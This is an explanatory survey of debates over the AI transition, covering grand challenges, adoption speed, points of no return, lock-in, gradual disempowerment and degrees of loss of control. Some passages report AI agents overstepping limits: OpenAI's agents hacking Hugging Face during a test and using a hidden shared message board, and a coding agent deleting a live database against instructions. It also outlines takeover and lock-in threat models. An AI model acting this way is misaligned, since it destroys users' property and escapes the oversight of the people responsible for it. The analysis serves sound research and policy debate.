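- Claims on resources in the solar system and beyond.
- Digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.
- Competition that rewards whichever country or company is least careful.
- Damage to public reasoning from AI that can argue persuasively for anything.

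People who hold this view also think we must prepare to use the benefits of AI well, since society could fail to share new wealth or could ignore good advice from AI. They expect challenges that nobody has thought of, as most people in 1925 would not have foreseen nuclear weapons.

The danger of autocracy is easy to understand without a forecast of growth. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI that did their jobs and always obeyed would remove that check. It could help an elected leader seize power or keep a dictator in place.

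The argument about space is more speculative. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that industrialised space first could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. In later work for Forethought, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about an 85 percent chance that growth in space would give the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5 percent chance that it would allow a decisive advantage.

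Companies will have commercial reasons to shape what AIs say about their own feelings, whatever the truth. They will want AI companions that seem to have feelings, but they will also want AI that denies having morally important ones, because rights for AI would be inconvenient for its owners. An AI's statements about itself would therefore be poor evidence of whether it has feelings. Even a society that agreed some AIs were conscious would struggle to give them political rights, since "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

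Working on one challenge can make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give a few people enormous power. Giving digital beings legal rights might make them less inclined to seize power, but it could also restrict the methods researchers use to align them. People who work on alignment therefore have a good reason to pay attention to the other challenges, even if they think alignment matters most.

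### Leaving the problems to future AI

One objection is that most of this work can wait, because the other preparations will not matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence will be much better than today's officials and philosophers at tasks like writing space law. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some tasks. They see limited value in searching for drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far faster, and they think most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait too.

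MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some challenges will arrive before AI can solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. That group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and would be unlikely to ask it to restore democracy. They expect this danger to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI to seize power while helping people who already had some.

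This part of the reply is strong, and it depends far more on the order of events than on their speed. A coup five years before superintelligence is as hard to undo as one five months before.

Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won. Before anyone has superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed share of its benefits to a gamble on getting everything. In a hypothetical example, each country's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so each increase matters less than the last. The United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it accepts any guaranteed share above 64 percent (0.8 squared). China thinks its own chance is 40 percent, so it accepts anything above 16 percent. These chances add up to 120 percent, so at least one country is overconfident. But their minimum demands add up to only 80 percent of the benefits,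 so a deal is possible until one country wins and no longer has a reason to offer one.

The winner would also have little reason to keep a deal it had already made, and might be strong enough to ignore the loser's protests. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help. But then countries may need very advanced AI to enforce an agreement they must sign before superintelligence exists. Their case for acting early is stronger for domestic rules against coups, because courts, soldiers and voters can still enforce those rules today.

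The rest of the reply depends heavily on how fast progress happens. Negotiating treaties and training officials takes years, and politicians and chief executives often stay in their jobs for years. If a century of progress takes a decade, a government that waits for good AI advice may start too late. If that progress takes 30 years, the same government can make a mistake, see the results and try again, with better AI helping each time.

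Collingridge's dilemma also makes early rules riskier if change is slow. A detailed charter of rights for digital beings written in 2026 could easily protect the wrong things. Some of the paper's proposals avoid this by being temporary or conditional. For instance, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide international approval. They could also write limits on claiming space resources that apply only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Either measure would do little harm if the explosion never came.

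### The objection that takeover comes first

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause, made the sharpest published criticism in the discussion under the forum post where Moorhouse, MacAskill and Forethought (2025) announced the paper. He objected that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned, even in principle. He put the chance of AI takeover at about 90 percent and argued that the only practical response was to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would also remove nearly all the other challenges.

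Moorhouse replied that someone who thinks takeover has a 1 percent chance expects the other challenges to matter in 99 percent of futures, while someone who puts the chance at 60 percent expects them to matter in 40 percent. Work on those challenges is therefore about 40 percent as valuable at the higher estimate, and about 10 percent as valuable at Colbourn's estimate of 90 percent. Work on preventing takeover becomes 60 or 90 times as valuable as it is at 1 percent. So a pessimist should put much more effort into preventing takeover but still see value in the other work, provided that extra effort is equally useful in both areas.

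Colbourn rejected that last assumption because he thought only a halt could work. But a ban on superintelligence would not remove the other challenges as neatly as he suggested. AI well short of superintelligence could still help a government watch its citizens or replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Countries that adopted the ban would also need protection against those uses.

Moorhouse did concede to Colbourn that the paper should perhaps have put more emphasis on pausing as an option. They also argued about its suggestion that developers could start the intelligence explosion earlier, using up easy improvements so that the fastest period would be less extreme. Colbourn called this reckless because nobody knows at what point self-improvement would run away. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally made a runaway process earlier or more likely, and accepted that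 researchers know little about where the thresholds are. That makes it hard to see how anyone could follow the suggestion safely.

### Measuring preparation for digital minds

For most grand challenges, nobody has tried to measure how ready governments are, but digital minds are an exception. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, scores 30 countries and the European Union on how prepared they are for the possibility that some AI systems can feel pleasure or suffering. The index makes no claim about whether that will happen. Rost cites a survey by Caviola and Saad in which 67 specialists gave a median 20 percent chance that someone would create digital minds by 2030.

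The index has six categories. Policy and the readiness of professions such as law, medicine and journalism each count for 20 percent of the total. Research, public discussion, institutional engagement and the general ability to adapt each count for 15 percent. Language models scored every jurisdiction against written criteria. Reviewers then revised the scores, with input from an advisory board, until they stabilized.

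Britain came first with 49 points out of 100, followed by the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. Turkey came last with 14.25. Eight jurisdictions scored in the "partially prepared" band (40 to 59), and none scored higher. Research scored higher than the professions in all 31 jurisdictions, with an average of 50 compared with 17. Rost gives the example of therapists who find little guidance in the clinical literature when patients grieve because a company has altered or shut down an AI companion.

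The exact scores are not very reliable. Across repeated runs, the Netherlands scored from 30.4 to 50.3. Rost writes that the United States stayed in the same band in every run, but its reported range starts at 38.5, which is below that band. The weighted average of its six published category scores is 43.5, not the reported 45.25. Rost attributes such differences to rounding, but rounding each category to a whole number could change the average by at most half a point. No independent raters checked the results, and Rost directs the organisation that produced the index.

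What the index measures is also debatable, because a country can earn points for institutions that have never considered AI consciousness. China scores fairly well on institutional engagement because it has AI ethics committees, although Rost acknowledges that they are concerned with security, competitiveness and stability rather than consciousness.

The main finding is more reliable than the ranking, since even Britain's highest-scoring run, at 50.4, was almost ten points below the next band. The finding is also consistent with current law, as the EU's AI Act has no provisions on the moral status of AI. The closest model Rost identifies is Britain's 2022 act on animal sentience, which created a standing committee to examine government policy. Low scores are to be expected for such a new problem, but they would matter much more if AI sentience became plausible within a few years than if it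 took several decades.

### Adapting after a capability has spread

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly want society to prepare before the most powerful AI arrives. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines what society can do once a dangerous capability is widely available. Restricting AI models gets harder as they get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in compute, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If this continues, regulators who rely only on controlling developers will eventually have to watch a huge number of small developers.

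The authors compare adaptation to building flood defences alongside cutting carbon emissions. They divide the route from an AI capability to its final damage into steps, and look for ways to intervene at each. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets:

- To *avoid* the attack, the company makes its employees' contact details harder to find.
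- To *defend* against an attack that happens anyway, it trains staff to recognise such emails and lets very few people see the most sensitive files.
- To *remedy* a successful theft, it has already placed false documents among the real ones, so the buyer cannot tell which to trust.

The same approach works reasonably well for several larger problems. Hospitals can keep backup power in case an AI-assisted attack disables the grid, and a government can rerun an election, as Germany and Malawi have done, if investigators find serious manipulation. For engineered pathogens, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors and systems that detect new diseases early. All three would also help against natural epidemics.

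Adaptation takes time. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm, and warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond. They hope defenders can use frontier models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similarly capable models. That works only while nobody steals the frontier models and they stay more capable than the widely available ones.

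Remedies also need institutions that still function. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. That could work if a company had unwisely put an AI system in charge of hiring or lending. It would help little after an AI-enabled coup, because the people who had seized power would also control the agencies.

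## The view that existing institutions can adapt as AI spreads

Society has a better chance of defending itself and recovering if AI changes it slowly enough for institutions to keep working. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the change to be that slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

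They accept that AI is important and that its abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Where they disagree with people who want a pause is over what happens between a new ability and its effects on the world. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the argument to the claim that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If so, a company could greatly improve its models in a month and everyone else would still have years to respond.

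### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations use the products and rearrange their work around them. A breakthrough directly speeds up only the first stage.

AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a simulated game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this has taken more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of testing far beyond the last.

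Products can also fail in ways that their developers' tests miss. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having spotted the infection first. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures help explain why organisations still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods to make important predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime.

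Even electricity took a long time to adopt, and it barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Early figures suggest that many people can use generative AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

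Some of the delay is deliberate. Regulators check medical devices before hospitals can use them, and doctors who rely on bad advice risk a malpractice suit. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep these safeguards and strengthen them where necessary. They also expect institutions to learn from accidents, as they did after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

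Their best example of this working is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Their counterexample is social media, where harm is hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. Several of the grand challenges that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, such as damage to public reasoning, look more like social media, so the record of car safety is weak evidence that institutions will handle them well.

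### Resilience or confinement

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few developers through licences, export controls and bans on publishing model weights.

They doubt that confinement would work, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Confinement could also create new dangers. If thousands of products depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model would expose all the products built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Power would also concentrate in a few companies, and only their employees would have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. If a thief published a model's weights,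 a country that had relied on confinement might have few other defences.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Confining the best models could therefore delay public access to similar capabilities by a few months, which they agree might help defenders prepare. For a longer delay, a government would have to restrict open models and online access to capable ones, and perhaps approve each release. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later eased its restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

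Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that software tools have for years found security flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders used these tools, which were free to everyone, to fix their own systems. They admit that the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Society could tolerate that because the sites came back. A similar period with engineered pathogens could kill a great many people before the defences caught up, so the precedent is much more reassuring for ordinary cyberattacks than for biology.

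Open models pose another difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups, and they think three would help however AI develops. These three include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government and building early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes encouraging open releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the fourth group's policies cautiously while improving governments' readiness to change course. But a government that later restricted open releases could not undo earlier ones.

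Resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, along with help for schools, hospitals and power companies that cannot defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American federal government is not known for being good at these tasks and that its work on resilience so far has been underwhelming, which is the most awkward problem for their view. They answer that better ordinary policymaking would help with every future technology as well as AI. That is a good reason to improve policymaking, but it gives little assurance that it will improve in time.

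### Present harms, and the case for speed

Another argument for leaving extreme risks until later is that attention is scarce. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent harms from AI. It says developers must eventually deal with the danger of superintelligence, but that the danger is remote. As evidence, it cites a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician.

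That second reason is out of date, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. This makes postponing the problem much harder to justify. The point about scarce resources still partly holds, since a regulator with ten experts cannot investigate everything. Brookings also notes that work on the misbehaviour of today's models may help with later ones.

The Trump administration wants light regulation for another reason, to keep the United States ahead of other countries, especially China. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treats slow adoption as a problem to fix and proposes removing rules that hold AI back. Supporters of voluntary safety measures argue that companies can revise them quickly, while binding rules could become obsolete and would slow American companies but not their foreign rivals.

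In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan described a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders more time. But their forecast of gradual change depends partly on the rules that make hospitals and carmakers cautious. A government that removes those rules to speed up adoption leaves institutions less time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan also support measures that a purely voluntary approach would not guarantee, including transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

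### Adoption in 2026

Software development is a demanding test of the slow-adoption argument, because AI is especially good at it and few regulations restrict its use there. If organisations still slow its adoption in software, they will probably do so in medicine and law too.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched developers and compared how their work changed after they adopted each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 percent. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 percent increase led to only about 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. IT Brew reports that with agents that work alongside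 a developer, lines of code rose by 741 percent and releases by only 20 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Under the standard formula, if AI and human effort start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, doubling AI effort raises output by about 21 percent, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent. That limit would rise if AI took over some of the human tasks, so the estimate describes how people worked with the tools of the time and may not hold for later ones. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

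He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The average more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

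AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 to 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

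This only partly supports the normal view. The gains came gradually and were much smaller in old code than in new, as one would expect if organisations limit the speed of adoption. But the doubling took ten months, while factories took decades to benefit from electricity.

The company also kept up its pace by checking less of the work by hand. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers later reversed the same proportion of changes as before, so the drop in human review may not have mattered much, but the reversal rate is a crude measure of quality.

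In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will go on checking and understanding what development teams deliver, because the teams must answer for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. These figures suggest that some teams will accept less checking when under pressure.

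The same essay has better evidence on jobs, and the economic half of the normal view has held up well so far. Since March 2025, employers who report mass layoffs to New York State have had to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had named AI, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report it, but in a survey of more than 1,000 executives, only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, while 21 percent had made them in anticipation of AI.

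### What can happen before AI spreads

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that half in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but was far more worried about safety. In their reply to him, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that someone who attacks a hospital's computers does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, rather than on slow adoption.

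Recursive self-improvement avoids the slow stages too. An AI company can use an automated researcher itself without finding other customers, and it can start before anyone outside has heard of the new model. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that in 2022 AI succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person around 30 seconds, and that by spring 2026 it did so at tasks that take around 12 hours. Companies could use such models to create much stronger ones while most of the economy was still adjusting to the old ones.

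Harm can also happen during development, as it did when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, nobody noticed until afterwards that models had had access to what amounted to a shared message board for months while OpenAI was training them. The hack contradicts the claim that risks arise only with deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company's own tests, in which case rules that apply to finished products come too late.

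Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for data from real-world experiments. They also cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 90 percent of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about nine times faster. If AI speeds up half of research that much, the whole goes about twice as fast.

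Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators, including researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested which parts remain slow by giving agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that the papers' original authors reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

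Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the research, and say they recruited collaborators who did not all share it.

AI has done better on narrower research tasks. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, an AI-based method that was applied to a piece of code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. In January 2026, its version beat the best human ones by more than 15 percent. Expert engineers judged its strategy similar to that of the best humans but better executed. The post contrasts such work with deeper human contributions like Muon, a training method that came from original research and cut the training time of a small language model by 21 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect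 AI to keep making quick progress on tasks where success is easy to measure, such as making code faster.

The rejected papers can be reconciled with METR's October assessment, from which forecasters inferred that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, AI would need to eliminate only about 41 percent of the time that research takes to produce that speed-up, and writing code and running experiments could plausibly account for that much. A tenfold speed-up would require eliminating 90 percent, which probably includes much of the judgement that the agents lacked. The rejected papers are therefore some evidence that full automation had not arrived, but weak evidence that it is far away. They also give little reassurance to an institution already struggling to keep up with research at 1.7 times the old speed.

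### What would count against each side

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. That is a clear test, but by the time such AI was deployed, there might be little chance to prepare.

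Earlier evidence could come from research inside AI companies. If AI took over nearly all of that research and progress then kept accelerating, the outside obstacles would be weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If progress instead soon levelled off for lack of compute or real-world data, that would be strong evidence against the *AI 2027* forecast.

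Another test of this view is how quickly organizations adopt AI for highly consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of this kind, even where no regulation prevented it. If hospitals or banks began handing such tasks to AI within months of each new release, the argument that institutions have time to adapt would be much weaker. The argument for resilience would be weaker if attacks did more damage as capable models spread, even though defenders had the same models.

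New abilities alone would not show which camp is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly. Even so, both camps have already underestimated AI's abilities. Their joint statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that success in mathematics is easy to check and needs no laboratory. AI that was equally good at choosing research questions and recognising dead ends would be much stronger evidence against their view.

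Such a change would probably appear first inside an AI company, so the public might not learn of it promptly. The two camps agreed that rapid gains made in secret could be catastrophic. They called for quick public disclosure of new capabilities, safety test results and incidents, and for governments to have enough technical expertise to understand this information.

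## Whether there is a point of no return, and whether anyone could see it coming

If AI research accelerated in secret, the consequences would depend partly on whether people could still change course once they found out. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date forecasters should care about is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce AI risks lose the ability to do so significantly. That day could come years before any AI system held political power.

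Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, was thinking about how people plan their careers. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results is a poor choice if the chance to influence events will be gone in five, even if the harm itself comes in fifteen. He gave three examples of how that chance could disappear:

- A company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
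- Many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving much faster than alignment research, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments and AI developers will not take the risks seriously.

AI has not seized power in any of these examples. Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for instance, come long after the emissions that cause them, so Ord advises focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

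The definition of a point of no return depends on who has to be able to act. Kokotajlo wrote about "AI risk reducers", and one of his examples includes the possibility that their community falls apart. A small group of researchers could lose its influence long before the American and Chinese governments lose theirs, so two forecasts of the point of no return may be about different groups losing influence.

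Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an earlier date that is even harder to notice (Gardels, *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, 2026). It is the date when the time left before people lose control of AI becomes shorter than the time they need to learn how to control it. Most of the people Russell talks to think that date has passed.

Passing Russell's date would be serious but reversible. Suppose loss of control is four years away and a solution is seven years away. If governments halved the speed of AI development while safety research kept its pace, loss of control would be eight years away and the solution would arrive in time. The point of no return comes when nobody can slow development enough for the solution to arrive first.

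### Why some changes are hard to undo

The simplest obstacle is physical, because the weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A company that destroyed a dangerous model could not prove to a rival country that it had done so. Barnett (2026), of MIRI, explains in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and that an insider or a spy may have taken a copy before anyone started watching. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

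Political obstacles are different, because a government could reverse its policy if enough people agreed. But as businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the drawbacks of restraint become immediate and obvious, and AI companies gain money and influence that they can use to lobby against it. Investors have also paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Barnett adds that job losses or AI-assisted crime could instead turn the public in favour of restraint.

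#### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a state of society stays in place for a very long time. Past regimes have not managed this; Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give several reasons why regimes change or collapse: foreign powers intervene, leaders die, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or citizens rebel. They argue that AI able to do any human job could weaken all of these pressures. A world government run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, no succession problem and no officials who might change sides.

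Such a government could also preserve its founders' goals precisely by storing them in many copies and letting the majority overrule any damaged copy. If each of three copies independently has a 1 percent chance of corruption, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five copies about once in 100,000. To stop its AI systems' values from slowly changing as they learned, the government could restart an original version and ask it to judge difficult new questions.

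Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution like this could last for millions of years if someone solves alignment and the institution starts with unchallenged military and economic power. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They also note that some stability would be good, for example if it protected basic human rights.

The moment of lock-in could be very hard to recognise. One definition places it at the time when uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future falls sharply, as judged by an observer who knows much more than anyone alive today. A regime could also first secure itself for a few decades and extend that later, so there might be no distinct moment of lock-in.

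#### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without a dictator or a rebellious AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human workers. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work, other states could become less accountable in the same way.

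Some obvious remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a growing economy and better public services could hide this loss of influence for some time. They do not know where the tipping points are, and list finding them as a research priority.

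In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes feedback that would speed up the decline but leaves out feedback that would resist it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of being replaced by AI could cause political movements or serious conflict well before AI had replaced most workers, which could stop or reverse the trend.

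The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture through which people might resist. Still, opposition has already started, with bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain. Whether it succeeds may depend on timing. A strike puts little pressure on an employer once AI can do the strikers' jobs, so workers have the most power to resist before most of the harm has appeared.

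### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided that further development was too dangerous. He starts from a particular plan, in which governments would:

- ban training runs above a set amount of compute;
- move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as factories make them;
- restrict research that would undermine the limit on compute;
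- let other countries verify that they were complying.

The plan focuses on training because it is much easier to police than inference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the trained model can take only a few.

Barnett then identifies fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, that would make this plan harder or impossible. He puts them in four groups and rates five of the pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

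| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; governments cannot track new chip production | Developers evade the monitoring of their chips |
| Limits on training compute | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need far less training compute | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research | |
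| Catastrophically dangerous models | Development of such a model; its release; release of AI that can survive and spread by itself | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Algorithmic progress shows how one development can lead to others. It means better training methods that produce the same ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

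Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a single chip could be enough after about ten and a half years. If they became sixty times as efficient every year, it would take less than three years. Progress might well slow before then, but the plan would become hard to enforce long before one chip was enough, because regulators would have to keep lowering the legal limit and monitoring smaller clusters, which are more numerous and easier to hide.

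Eventually someone could train a dangerous model on chips that no government was monitoring. If that model could do AI research, restrictions on human researchers would become much less effective. Its research could then make training even cheaper. Governments could not restore the earlier situation, because they cannot make people forget a training method that has spread.

#### How much the ratings tell us

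Barnett also maps which pathways could cause others, and this makes some of the "reversible" ones look more serious. By his account, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, states refusing verification and developers evading chip monitoring, are reversible by themselves. A government that refused inspections for five years could later allow them, but that would not remove a model built in the meantime.

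The ratings are one author's judgement. Barnett gives no scoring method, probabilities or dates, and MIRI supports a ban on superintelligence. Some are open to dispute. For example, he considers the influence of AI companies reversible, while Kulveit and colleagues describe how economic and political power could reinforce each other. The ratings also apply to one demanding plan. Barnett says the same monitoring would help governments that only wanted to slow or steer AI, but that it matters less for rules based on legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

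Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model causes a bigger problem. It covers models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. In August 2026 he treated existing models as falling outside this definition. The AI Futures Project estimates that by October AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is "substantial" help, and so about whether one of the five nearly irreversible developments has already happened.

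Other parts of the plan still look feasible, because chip production is highly concentrated and large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett therefore argues for cheap preparatory measures now, such as tracking chips. But he notes that the absolute number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, so a government could monitor most chips and still miss enough for a large training run.

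### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. An AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says the term covers a "very wide spectrum". On the loosest reading, it includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards. Many writers have instead treated loss of control as a threshold, with people either in control or not.

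Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to separate the minor cases from the catastrophic ones. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes limited harm and is easy to contain. In one real case, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after instructions not to change anything.
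- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one scenario, AI locks administrators out of critical systems and slows hospitals and ports to a crawl before people manage to take it offline.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

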